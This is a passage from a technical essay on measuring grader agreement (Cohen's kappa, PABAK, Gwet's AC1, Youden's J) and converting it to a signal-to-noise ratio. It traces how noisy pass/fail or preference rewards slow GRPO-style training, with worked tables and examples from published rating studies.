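| 0.67 | 14% | 14% | 0.73 |
| 0.77 | 0% | 19% | 0.81 |

The SNR is 1.0 in every row, so a trainer can compute it without knowing which row applies. The rows would still have different effects in training, because the reviewer in the top row rewards nearly a third of the bad memos and the one in the bottom row rewards none.

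One option is to assume equal error rates, which gives the third row. *TripScore* (2025), which builds a reward for travel plans, makes a similar assumption for annotators who choose among three labels. Their pairwise agreement of 71.7% then implies that a typical annotator matches the truth 83.9% of the time. As a check, the paper predicts how often all three annotators agree and comes close to the observed 59.0%. The check is weak, because pairwise agreement of 71.7% means all three must agree at least 57.5% of the time, whatever the pattern of errors. With only two labels, the check would test nothing. When three pass/fail verdicts aren't unanimous, exactly two of the three pairs disagree, so pairwise agreement determines the share of unanimous verdicts. For the medical prompts of Yazdani and colleagues, 94.6% agreement implies 91.9% unanimity, which is the figure they report.

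Equal error rates are also unlikely for some AI judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a judge checking for required elements accepted 10.4% of absent elements and rejected 0.1% of present ones.

That comparison needed gold labels, which are verdicts the researchers accept as true, and even a few of these can help a great deal. Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, had seven AI models judge whether answers matched a reference. In settings where J was only about 0.16, using gold labels for five to seven items cut the average error in the estimated base rate from 0.29 to 0.03. The way they chose those items makes this result look somewhat better than it should, and the labels didn't help identify which of the other answers were correct.

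Additional raters can replace gold labels if there are enough of them. Two reviewers with different error rates give three independent counts (both pass, only the first passes, only the second passes) but five unknowns. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* works this out for two malaria tests. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, describe two designs with as many counts as unknowns. Three tests on one population give seven of each, and two tests on two populations give six of each. For the memos, the two populations could be drafts from before and after training, if the reviewers' error rates are the same on both. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the two-population design can work very badly when the base rates are similar.

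Both designs and the formula with J assume that raters err independently given the truth. If one reviewer wrongly passes a bad memo, for example, the next reviewer must be no more likely than usual to pass it too. This assumption fails whenever some cases are harder than others. Uebersax (1987), in *Diversity of Decision-Making Models and the Measurement of Interrater Agreement*, considers patients with a disorder who each have a 70% chance of being diagnosed correctly. Two independent clinicians would both be right for 49% of them. If half the patients are easy cases with a 90% chance and half are hard cases with a 50% chance, the average is still 70%, but both clinicians are right for 53%.

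The effect on kappa can be large. Uebersax also considers clinicians who recognize some cases with certainty and guess the rest. Suppose that half the memos are good, and reviewers all recognize the same 80% of memos and toss a coin for the others. They get 90% of verdicts right and their kappa is 0.80. If every verdict had an independent 10% chance of error, kappa would be 0.64. A trainer who assumed equal and independent errors and worked back from 0.80 would get an error rate of about 5%, half the actual rate. The 0.80 is still the correct reliability of the verdicts, because Kraemer's general formula doesn't depend on how errors relate to the truth. Under that formula, a consistent tendency to pass a particular bad memo is part of that memo's true score.

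Zhang and Martinez found the same problem in AI judges. They asked each model for ten verdicts per item. On the easier half of their benchmark, the repeats were so similar that ten carried as much information as one or two independent verdicts. A statistical method that assumed independence underestimated the judges' total error rate (false positive rate plus false negative rate) in all 42 settings, typically by about 0.31.

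Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) prove in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* that without the assumption, when AI judges' errors can depend on each other in any way, the verdicts alone are compatible with every base rate from 0 to 1, however many judges there are. Outside evidence about accuracy narrows the range. If a trainer knows that at least 85% of good memos pass and at least 75% of bad ones fail, the paper's formula gives a base rate between 0.49 and 0.73 for a 62% pass rate.

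### When a verdict cuts a continuous quality

Memos usually vary in quality by degree, so a reviewer probably forms an overall impression on a continuous scale and passes a memo if that impression is above some threshold. The verdict is less reliable than the impression, whose reliability is rho.

Kraemer's model for this case assumes that the impressions follow a normal distribution. Suppose the threshold is at the median, so that half of all memos pass. Two reviewers' impressions of the same memo have a correlation of rho, and the probability that they fall on the same side of the median is 1/2 + arcsin(rho)/π, where arcsin(rho) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is rho. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses the complement of this expression for the share of comparisons in which two correlated qualities, such as truthfulness and following instructions, favor different answers.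 Chance agreement is 1/2, so kappa is twice the agreement minus 1:

kappa = (2/π) × arcsin(rho)

Kraemer gives the example of a rho of 0.70, which researchers usually consider acceptable. The highest kappa it can produce is 0.494, with the threshold at the median. As the threshold moves towards either extreme, kappa falls further below rho. A cut at the median lowers the SNR from 2.3 to 0.98, because a pass doesn't separate an excellent memo from a barely adequate one. According to Kraemer, asking raters for a finer scale when responses really fall into two classes also lowers reliability, because it adds noise.

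With a median cut, a trainer can recover the reliability of the impressions by running the formula backwards:

rho = sin(π × kappa / 2)

For a kappa of 0.50 this gives 0.71. That value is meaningful only if quality is continuous, and a single kappa can't show whether it is. Kraemer suggests collecting many independent verdicts per response and calculating the share that are passes. If responses are either good or bad, these shares should cluster around two values. Kraemer adds that it may be difficult to get enough verdicts to see the difference.

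### Pairwise preferences

A pairwise preference works the same way as a pass/fail verdict. The rater forms an impression of how much better response A is than response B, and chooses A if the difference is above zero. Because the labels A and B are arbitrary, zero is the median difference, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1.

Suppose two raters choose the same response in 73% of pairs, which gives a kappa of 0.46. The sine formula converts this to a reliability of 0.66 for the latent difference in score behind each choice, or an SNR of 1.95. Treating kappa itself as the reliability gives an SNR of 0.85 for the recorded choices.

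A training run that uses the choice as its reward, for instance 1 for beating a reference answer and 0 for losing to it, has the SNR of 0.85. A reward model uses the choices less directly. It commonly learns from them through the Bradley-Terry formula, which *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) states as

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R_A − R_B)

R_A and R_B are the rewards the model assigns, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns their difference into a probability. Each training example is still a choice with an SNR of 0.85, but the reward model combines thousands of them to estimate the latent score. So neither ratio is the SNR of the final reward, which also depends on how much training data the reward model had and how well it handles new responses.

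The higher figure also assumes that the differences are normally distributed. If instead every pair had one clearly better response and each rater independently missed it 16% of the time, raters would again agree on 73% of pairs, but there would be no underlying score more reliable than the choices themselves.

Published agreement rates are often lower than 73%. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% among its own annotators but gives 60% to 75% as the range elsewhere. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten people compare chatbot answers to their own questions twice, three days apart. They chose the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judging which of two arguments was more persuasive agreed 56% of the time. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), industry experts comparing AI systems' work with that of human professionals agreed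 70.8% of the time.

| Preference data | Agreement | Kappa | SNR of the choice | Latent rho | Latent SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | 56% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 68% | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 1.2 |
| *GDPval* | 71% | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 1.6 |
| Worked example | 73% | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 1.95 |

*STATe-of-Thoughts* also reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.118, which matches the kappa of 0.12 from the simple rule. The other two real cases are rougher. With 75 comparisons, the 68% could easily be anything from 57% to 79%, which puts the latent SNR anywhere from 0.3 to 3.6. The 68% also measures only how consistent people are with themselves. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan and colleagues allowed ties and gave half credit when only one expert called a tie. Two ties counted as full agreement, so the converted figures are probably a little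 high. They also found more agreement about the weaker AI models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's.

Twice the agreement minus 1 overstates kappa when one side wins most of the comparisons. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 78% agreement among AI judges comparing pairs of models, which would give a kappa of 0.56, but the reported kappa is 0.39. This gap would appear if one side won about 76% of comparisons, because more of the agreement would then be expected by chance. Randomly shuffling which response counts as A before computing kappa returns chance agreement to 50%. The stronger model's advantage then counts as signal, which is appropriate if a reward model is going to learn from it.

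Ties have the opposite effect, making the rule's kappa too low. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had pairs of computer science students label 720 comparisons from an Anthropic dataset, with "no preference" as a third option. The students in a pair gave the same label 59% of the time, which the rule would convert to a kappa of 0.18. The weighted kappa, which treats "no preference" as halfway between the two responses, was 0.40, for an SNR of 0.67. The same students also rated each response from 1 to 5. Preferences derived from those ratings had a kappa of 0.38, so Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that direct comparisons are more reliable, although developers often assume they are.

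Some of the highest published kappas come from data that was filtered to remove disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev scored each preference by strength, from −2 to 2, and found a weighted kappa of 0.43. Removing the 13% of pairs with the largest disagreements raised the kappa to 0.72 and the SNR from 0.75 to 2.6. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 for more than 40,000 comparisons, which converts to an SNR of 8.1. They collected three to five annotations per pair, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the pair if those three were still too far apart. Choosing the closest three out of five raises agreement even when every annotator is guessing, so the SNR of a new label from one of these annotators would probably be well below 8.1.

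## Why does kappa fall when one verdict is rare, and is that a flaw?

Discarding disputed comparisons raises kappa by raising agreement, but kappa can also change while agreement stays the same. *High agreement but low Kappa* (Feinstein and Cicchetti, 1990) describes two ways this happens, which statisticians now call the kappa paradoxes. Two raters who agree on most cases can have a low kappa if nearly all the cases fall into one category. At the same level of agreement, kappa can also be higher when the raters' pass rates differ than when they are similar.

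Gwet (2002), in *Inter-Rater Reliability*, illustrates both with tables of 100 cases. With "pass" and "fail" as the two verdicts, they are:

| | Both pass | Only A passes | Only B passes | Both fail | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half pass | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Most pass | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.375 |
| Similar pass rates | 45 | 15 | 25 | 15 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
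| Different pass rates | 25 | 35 | 5 | 35 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.26 |

The reviewers disagree about 20 of the 100 memos in both cases, so their observed agreement is 0.80. When each reviewer passes half the memos, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 for passes plus 0.5 × 0.5 for fails, or 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.60. When each passes 80%, chance agreement rises to 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.68, and kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375.

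In both of the other two examples, reviewer A passes 60% of the memos. If B passes 70%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.54. If B passes 30%, chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.46. Kappa is therefore twice as high when B is much stricter than A.

For two verdicts, one formula covers both paradoxes:

chance agreement = (1 + s² − d²) / 2

Here s is the sum of the two pass rates minus 1, and d is the difference between them. Lopsided verdicts make s large and raise chance agreement, while a difference in strictness lowers it. In 1993, Byrt and colleagues called s the prevalence index and d the bias index, according to Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014) in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*. Byrt and colleagues wanted researchers to report both alongside kappa, but Shankar and Bangdiwala note that researchers often don't.

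The second paradox mostly disappears when we look at the memos B passes. When B passes 70, A also passes 45 of them, or 64%, barely above A's overall pass rate of 60%. When B passes only 30, A passes 25 of them, or 83%. The strict B is better at picking out memos that A passes, and with pass rates of 60% and 30% the two could have agreed on at most 70 memos. The higher kappa is therefore right, and it converts to an SNR of 0.35, compared with 0.15 when B passes 70.

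### The same grader at different base rates

The first paradox has caused much more argument. Suppose two reviewers are as accurate as Kraemer's medical test, failing 5% of the good memos and passing 5% of the bad ones, and make their mistakes independently. They agree whenever both are right or both are wrong, which happens for 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of memos. The share of good memos makes no difference to that figure, but it makes a great deal of difference to kappa:

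| Share truly good | Agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa | SNR | Share of passes that are truly good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.905 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 4.3 | 95% |
| 20% | 0.905 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 2.7 | 83% |
| 10% | 0.905 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 1.5 | 68% |
| 5% | 0.905 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 50% |
| 1% | 0.905 | 0.89 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 16% |

Putting the formula for kappa into kappa / (1 − kappa) shows where the fall comes from:

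SNR = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − agreement)

For a pass/fail reward, the noise variance is half the disagreement rate, and the signal variance is half the amount by which agreement exceeds chance. The noise is therefore 0.0475 in every row. The signal falls from 0.2025 to 0.008 because memos differ very little in quality when nearly all of them are bad.

At a base rate of 1%, 1,000 memos include ten good ones. The reviewer is still right 95% of the time but passes about 50 bad memos along with nine or ten good ones, so roughly five out of six rewards go to bad memos.

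Bland warns in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that kappa is specific to a population, and that a sample with extra cases from a rare category will give a higher kappa than the population would. A trainer who tests these reviewers on a balanced set of memos will therefore overestimate the SNR if good memos are rare in training.

### The case against kappa

Critics of kappa see a defect in this table. The reviewers are equally careful in every row, yet their agreement falls from "very good" to "poor" on the statistician Douglas Altman's scale, which Bland reproduces. A researcher who saw only the kappa of 0.14 might replace two excellent reviewers.

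*Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* gives an example in which two rheumatologists look for worsening disease in 46 radiographs. In both versions, they agree on 38 of them. Kappa is 0.63 when 37% of the verdicts are "progression", and about 0.45 when 80% are. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024) reports that complaints of this kind about kappa and Krippendorff's alpha have grown since 2013. Many alternatives exist, but the same work cites a comparison in which 20 coefficients gave significantly different results on the same data.

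In a companion paper from 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein proposed reporting agreement separately for passes and fails, so that readers can see which verdict the reviewers agree on less. Positive agreement is the share of all passes given by the two reviewers that the other reviewer matched. Negative agreement is the same share for fails. In the example where the reviewers each pass 80%, they give 160 passes between them, of which 140 are matched, so positive agreement is 0.875. They give 40 fails, of which 20 are matched, so negative agreement is 0.50.

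Byrt and colleagues proposed the prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. It sets chance agreement to 0.50 regardless of how often the reviewers pass memos:

PABAK = 2 × agreement − 1

Both of the examples with 80% agreement have a PABAK of 0.60.

Gwet went further with a coefficient called AC1, which has the same form as kappa but sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average pass rate. When reviewers pass half the memos, chance agreement is 0.50, as in kappa. When they pass 80%, it is 0.32, compared with 0.68 in kappa, and AC1 is 0.71. For the same observed agreement, AC1 therefore rises as verdicts become more lopsided, while kappa falls.

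Gwet accepts that a coefficient can vary with the base rate but objects to the way kappa varies. Gwet argues that if raters are good at recognizing both kinds of case, a measure of their reliability should be high whether positive cases are rare or common. In Gwet's table, raters classify 90% of each kind of case correctly and therefore agree on 82% of cases. As the share of positive cases falls from 50% to 1%, kappa falls from 0.64 to 0.07, while AC1 rises from 0.64 to 0.78. If every case is positive, kappa is 0, which Gwet finds hard to explain for such capable raters.

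The choice between AC1 and kappa hardly matters when verdicts are spread over several categories. Gwet (2008), in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters*, analyzes a study in which nine psychologists sorted 40 images into five stages of physical development. AC1 was 0.63 and kappa was 0.62.

### The case for kappa

Kraemer would expect the kappa of 0 that puzzles Gwet, because her population model defines kappa as a reliability. If every memo is good, there are no real differences to detect, so any variation in the verdicts is error.

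Bland has an example that makes the risk of abandoning kappa plain. Observer A answers "yes" for 20 of 100 cases. Observer B also answers "yes" 20 times, and the two agree on 80 cases. Observer C answers "no" every time without distinguishing between cases at all, and also agrees with A on 80. Observer D gives 20 "yes" answers that are unrelated to A's, and agrees with A on 68. AC1 and PABAK follow from the same counts:

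| Pair | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| A and D | 0.68 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.53 |

AC1 is higher for observer C, who never answers "yes", than for the observer who finds half of A's positive cases. C's verdicts would be useless as a reward because they are all the same.

Defenders of Krippendorff's alpha, which falls in the same way as kappa, argue that a researcher needs enough cases of both categories to find out whether raters can tell them apart. Suppose that every memo in a study is bad and two reviewers each pass 5% of them by mistake. Their verdicts look exactly like those of two reviewers who pass 5% of memos at random without reading them, so no coefficient computed from the verdicts could separate the careful reviewers from the careless ones. In both cases, agreement is 90.5%, kappa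 is 0, PABAK is 0.81 and AC1 is 0.90. The SNR of the reward is also 0 in both cases, so kappa's value of 0 is correct.

The critics are right that a low kappa on lopsided data is not evidence that the raters are bad. It may also be a poor estimate of kappa. Bland's formula for the standard error divides by one minus chance agreement, which shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided, so the uncertainty grows. With 1,000 memos, the 95% margin of error for the reviewers in the fixed-error table is about 0.04 when half the memos are good and 0.16 when 1% are. In the 1% case, the kappa of 0.14 could easily come out as 0 or 0.3, and getting the smaller margin would take about 20 times as many memos.

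Vach and Gerke point out in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* that the two coefficients compare agreement with conceptually different things and respond to the base rate in completely different ways. A researcher who gets a disappointing kappa and reports AC1 instead is therefore answering a different question.

### What the alternatives measure

A little algebra shows that PABAK and kappa can both be right. Suppose a grader has the same error rate, e, on good and bad memos, and a second grader makes independent errors at the same rate. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2e(1 − e). Since PABAK is 1 minus twice the disagreement rate,

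PABAK = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)² = J²

Since J doesn't depend on the base rate, PABAK measures the grader, while kappa measures the reliability of the grader's verdicts at the current base rate. The two are equal when half the memos are good. For the reviewers with 5% error rates, J² is 0.81, the kappa in the first row of their table.

Under these assumptions, PABAK converts to an SNR once the trainer knows the base rate, p:

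SNR = 4p(1 − p) × PABAK / (1 − PABAK)

Bland gives an equivalent formula for kappa. Its first factor is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.19 when p is 0.05 and 0.04 when p is 0.01. A trainer who has measured a grader on a balanced set can use the formula to predict the SNR on an unbalanced one, as long as the error rates stay the same.

The formula fails if the grader makes one kind of mistake more often than the other. One of the cases Shankar and Bangdiwala examine has a false negative rate of 5% and a false positive rate of 30%. J is 0.65, so J² is 0.42. But PABAK is 0.19 when 5% of the memos are good and 0.78 when 95% are, because this grader makes most of its mistakes on bad memos. The actual SNRs are 0.10 and 0.36. Putting each PABAK into the formula would give 0.05 and 0.66, which is half the right answer in one case and nearly double in the other. Converting kappa still works, because Kraemer's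 general result doesn't assume equal error rates. (Kappa is 0.09 in the first case and 0.27 in the second.)

For PABAK to equal J², the graders' errors must also be independent. When graders tend to make the same mistakes, they agree more often, so PABAK overstates how well they separate good from bad.

AC1 has no general conversion at all. If both reviewers pass the same share of memos, q, the two coefficients are:

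kappa = 1 − disagreement / (2q(1 − q))

AC1 = 1 − disagreement / (1 − 2q(1 − q))

Kappa divides the disagreement by 2q(1 − q), which is twice the total variance, so the fraction is the noise's share of that variance. AC1 divides the same disagreement by a quantity that isn't a variance and that approaches 1 as the verdicts become more uniform, so AC1 is close to raw agreement when the verdicts are very lopsided.

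For the reviewers with 5% error rates, AC1 rises slightly from 0.885 to 0.893 when the share of good memos falls from 5% to 1%, but the SNR falls from 0.81 to 0.17. AC1 alone is therefore not enough to determine the SNR. Someone who also knows the pass rate can work out the disagreement rate and compute the SNR from that.

Positive and negative agreement keep everything the conversion needs. When the reviewers have the same pass rate,

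kappa = positive agreement + negative agreement − 1

At the 1% base rate, positive agreement is 0.195 and negative agreement is 0.95, which gives the kappa of 0.14. A trainer can also see from the positive agreement that a second reviewer would confirm only about a fifth of the passes. These two figures are probably the most useful thing to report for a reward with rare verdicts.

### Lopsided verdicts in 2026

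In recent AI research, verdicts are often lopsided because AI systems do uniformly well or badly on the task being rated. In *From Judgments to Issues* (Piccioli, Santin and colleagues, 2026), an AI model broke Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues and summarized each one. Two tax-law experts rated the summaries of 28 issues from 1 to 5. For form, which includes readability and legal terminology, they gave the same score 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point. Kappa was −0.11, while Gwet's AC2, a version of AC1 for graded scales, was 0.98.

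The published averages are enough to reconstruct the ratings. One expert gave four summaries a 4 and the rest a 5. The other gave a 4 to two summaries that the first had given a 5, and a 5 to the rest. Kappa is therefore negative and can't be a share of variance, so the best estimate of the SNR is zero, but 28 issues are far too few to be sure. If both experts had given a 4 to just one summary in common, with the same number of 4s each, kappa would have been 0.26.

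Piccioli and colleagues think AC2 represents the experts' agreement more faithfully than kappa does. They wanted to show that experts approve of the summaries, and the high scores and rare disagreements are good evidence of that. But AC2 can be a poor guide for choosing a reward. When the experts scored how well the model had chosen the level of generality for each issue, they gave the same score only 64.3% of the time, and AC2 was lower than for form, at 0.93. Their scores varied more, though, and the quadratically weighted kappa was 0.48, which gives an SNR of about 0.9. A trainer who chose the reward by AC2 would pick form over generality, even though the form scores had no detectable signal.

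Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, reported PABAK and AC1 instead of kappa, on the grounds that kappa collapses when labels are lopsided. In one set of 100 pairs of answers, two annotators agreed on 96%, PABAK was 0.92 and AC1 was 0.958. Both annotators preferred the answer without citations in only one pair. If the label is whether an annotator preferred that answer, the counts imply a kappa of about 0.31 and an SNR of about 0.45. Zhao and colleagues wanted to show that these pairs had no clear winner, and the raw counts do show that, but anyone who took the AC1 of 0.958 for the reliability of the preferences would be misled.

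In *Code as a Weapon* (Young and Moody, 2026), five AI judges sorted 6,675 prompts from eight collections into requests for working malicious code and requests for harmful knowledge. Four of the collections were almost entirely requests for code. On these four, average agreement ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, while kappa ranged from −0.006 to −0.081. On the three mixed collections large enough for the calculation, kappa was between 0.66 and 0.91.

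Two of the collections make a useful comparison:

| Collection | Majority verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedCode | 160 code, 0 knowledge | 0.85 | −0.08 | about 0 |
| CySecBench | 702 code, 1,118 knowledge | 0.84 | 0.66 | 2.0 |

The judges agree about equally often on CySecBench and RedCode. The CySecBench result shows that they can tell the two kinds of request apart, so the RedCode result doesn't mean they are incompetent.

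Young and Moody call kappa uninformative on the lopsided collections and recommend average agreement instead. They attribute the negative values to numerical instability as chance agreement approaches 1. That explanation fits RedCode poorly, because chance agreement there was 0.86 and the confidence interval for kappa was narrow, from −0.10 to −0.06. The judges were unanimous on 100 of the 160 prompts and split four to one on the other 60. If the dissents had fallen at random, about eight prompts would have had two or more dissents. They were spread more evenly than that, as they would be if one judge did most of the dissenting. This makes kappa slightly negative, and the verdicts would be noise if used as a reward.

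In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 AI models the same 30 messages, one a day, from a simulated user sliding into psychosis. Four psychology students rated how far each reply recognized the problem, from 1 for naive engagement to 4 for a stable clinical view. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.761 across all the models. For individual models, it ranged from 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose replies moved from the bottom of the scale to the top, to below zero for four models whose replies stayed at the bottom throughout.

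Sterna and colleagues attribute the negative values to the lack of true variance, and add that the raters agreed most about these models. Both statements are correct, and the ratings are good evidence that the four models fail to recognize a crisis. But training one of them to do so would require rewarding some of its replies over others, and the students' ratings could hardly help with that until the model produced some replies that deserved more than a 1.

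## What does a given signal-to-noise ratio do to a training update?

If noise flips the sign of a response's advantage, GRPO discourages a good memo or encourages a bad one.

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, work out how often this happens. They study AI judges that score travel plans for groups of people with conflicting wishes, but their derivation applies to any numerical reward. Subtracting the group mean from each reward gives

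observed gap = true gap + (error − group's mean error)

If the errors are independent, the part in brackets has a variance of (1 − 1/G) times the error variance, where G is the number of responses in the group. The factor is slightly below 1 because each response's own error is also part of the group's mean. The signal is the variance of the true gaps:

SNR within a group = variance of true gaps / error variance

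Now take a response whose true score is one standard deviation above the group mean. Its advantage has the right sign unless the errors pull it down by more than that. If the errors are also normally distributed,

P(correct sign) = Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Random guessing would get the sign right 50% of the time.

| SNR | Rho | Correct sign, response one SD from the mean (G = 8) | Correct sign, average response |
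|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.2 | 70% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | 0.8 | 98% | 85% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 99.9% | 90% |

Zheng and colleagues call their figures a best case, partly because most responses lie within one standard deviation of the mean. The last column accounts for these smaller gaps. If the true scores are also normally distributed, true and observed gaps have a correlation of √rho, and the arcsine formula for two correlated impressions gives an average probability of 1/2 + arcsin(√rho)/π that an advantage has the right sign. Even at an SNR of 4, 15% of advantages have the wrong sign, but most of these belong to nearly average memos, where a wrong sign does little damage.

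Zheng and colleagues also warn that errors are correlated across responses to the same prompt, which they expect to lower the effective SNR. Whether it does depends on the kind of correlation. Subtracting the group mean removes an error that raises all eight scores equally, but an error that raises only some of them, such as a judge's preference for long memos, stays in the advantages.

All of this concerns differences between responses to a single prompt, and rho and SNR have that meaning in the rest of this section.

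### A smaller step or a noisier one

Each response has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would make that response more likely. The update is the average of these gradients, each multiplied by its response's advantage. Noise can change the expected update, the scatter around it, or both.

Suppose the trainer subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in Dr. GRPO. A memo's error averages to zero over reviewers, so its expected advantage is still its true gap, and the expected update is the same as with a perfect reward. But the variance of the advantages is the observed variance, which equals the true-score variance divided by rho. The average squared length of the update (its second moment) therefore grows by a factor of about 1/rho.

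With division, the opposite happens. The observed standard deviation is the true one divided by √rho, so

expected advantage = true gap / observed SD = √rho × (true gap / true SD)

Advantages have a variance of 1 however noisy the scores are, so noise leaves the update's second moment about the same but multiplies the expected update by √rho. A memo whose true score is one standard deviation above the mean gets an advantage of 1 from a perfect reward and an expected advantage of 0.71 at an SNR of 1. This treats the standard deviation as fixed, which is reasonable for a large group. If true scores and errors are both normal, the average factor is √rho at any group size.

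Both versions lose the same amount of information. A trainer who divides could restore the expected update by raising the learning rate by a factor of 1/√rho, but the update's second moment would then grow by a factor of 1/rho, as it does without division. Either way, averaging the update to the same relative precision takes about 1/rho times as many responses. Since 1/rho equals 1 + 1/SNR, that means five times as many at an SNR of 0.25, twice as many at 1, and 25% more at 4.

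This gives a rule for choosing between more reviewers per memo and more memos. If generating a memo and training on it costs as much as c grades, and k reviewers grade each memo, the total cost of reaching a given precision is proportional to (c + k) × (1 + 1/(k × SNR)). This is lowest when k = √(c/SNR). For example, if a memo costs as much as four grades and the SNR is 1, two reviewers per memo is best. If grading is nearly the whole cost, it is usually best to have one reviewer per memo and grade more memos.

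These results assume that errors are independent across responses, have the same variance, and are unrelated to the direction in which each response pulls the model. They also assume that good and bad responses pull about equally hard.

*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on Reddit threads in which an average of 5.3 people answer a request for film recommendations. The usual method draws one of those people and rewards a model's list for matching the films they named. Which person it draws accounts for 85% of the variance in the advantages, which implies an SNR of about 0.18. Individual tastes are error in a reward that should represent everyone who answered, even though none of these people are making mistakes.

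Li and colleagues prove that averaging the reward over everyone who replied leaves the expected update unchanged and reduces its variance, as long as the scale of the advantages is fixed. They tested this with a scale computed over the whole training batch. After 2,000 steps, a small model trained on the averaged reward recovered 21.8% of the titles people had named, compared with 20.4% when the reward came from one person. Averaging over more people helped roughly in proportion to the noise it removed.

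The proof doesn't cover division by each group's own standard deviation. Suppose one list in a group includes a title that only one of 40 people named, and the other lists include no named titles. The group's standard deviation is then tiny, and dividing by it gives that list as large an advantage as it would get if all 40 people had named the title.

Something similar happens with numerical grades. Suppose the error variance is 1 on two prompts, but the true-score variance is 4 on the first and 0.25 on the second. After division, advantages have the same variance on both prompts, but error makes up 20% of it on the first and 80% on the second. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) leaves out the division because it amplifies noise in rewards of this kind.

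### Pass/fail rewards

For pass/fail verdicts, the size of the expected update depends on Youden's J. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, consider a grader with one error rate for all good responses and another for all bad ones. Good responses pass more often by J. After division by the standard deviation of the verdicts, σ = √(q(1 − q)), the average advantage of good responses exceeds that of bad ones by

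advantage gap = J / σ

The earlier reviewer with a J of 0.7 passes 62% of memos when 60% are good, so σ is 0.485 and the gap is 0.7 / 0.485, or 1.44. A perfect reviewer would have a gap of 1 / √(0.6 × 0.4), or 2.04.

Rad and colleagues put this gap into a mean-field equation, which describes the expected course of training with large groups and small steps. Their p is the share of bad responses, written b here to avoid confusion with the base rate. With a learning rate of η and one typical good and one typical bad response,

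db/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [b(1 − b)]²

One factor of b(1 − b) reflects how often training contrasts a good response with a bad one. The other appears because the same change in the model's internal scores moves a probability less when that probability is near 0 or 1.

A perfect grader has the same equation with J = 1 and σ = √(p(1 − p)), where p is again the share of good responses. Dividing one equation by the other leaves

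relative speed = J × √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)) = √kappa

The last step uses Kraemer's formula for kappa between two such graders with independent errors. The result is derived from the two papers but appears in neither. For the reviewer in the example, kappa is 0.50 and the relative speed is 1.44 / 2.04, or 0.71. Since kappa is the reliability of a pass/fail reward, the result is the same √rho as for numerical rewards.

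*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) derives the same shrinkage factor differently, in terms of error rates. It also shows that without division by the standard deviation, the factor is J. The expected update then shrinks equally at every base rate, but the scatter doesn't, so the trainer still needs about 1/kappa times as many responses for the same precision.

Rad and colleagues suggest a simpler rule: training with a grader whose J is 0.5 takes about twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. Their rule leaves out the change in σ. It is correct when half the responses are good and the two error rates are equal, but it can greatly underestimate the number of steps when good responses are rare.

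### One grader, many signal-to-noise ratios

A grader that makes both kinds of error 10% of the time has a J of 0.8. Its kappa and relative speed depend on the prompt:

| Share truly good | Kappa | SNR | Speed relative to a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 1.8 | 0.80 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.26 |

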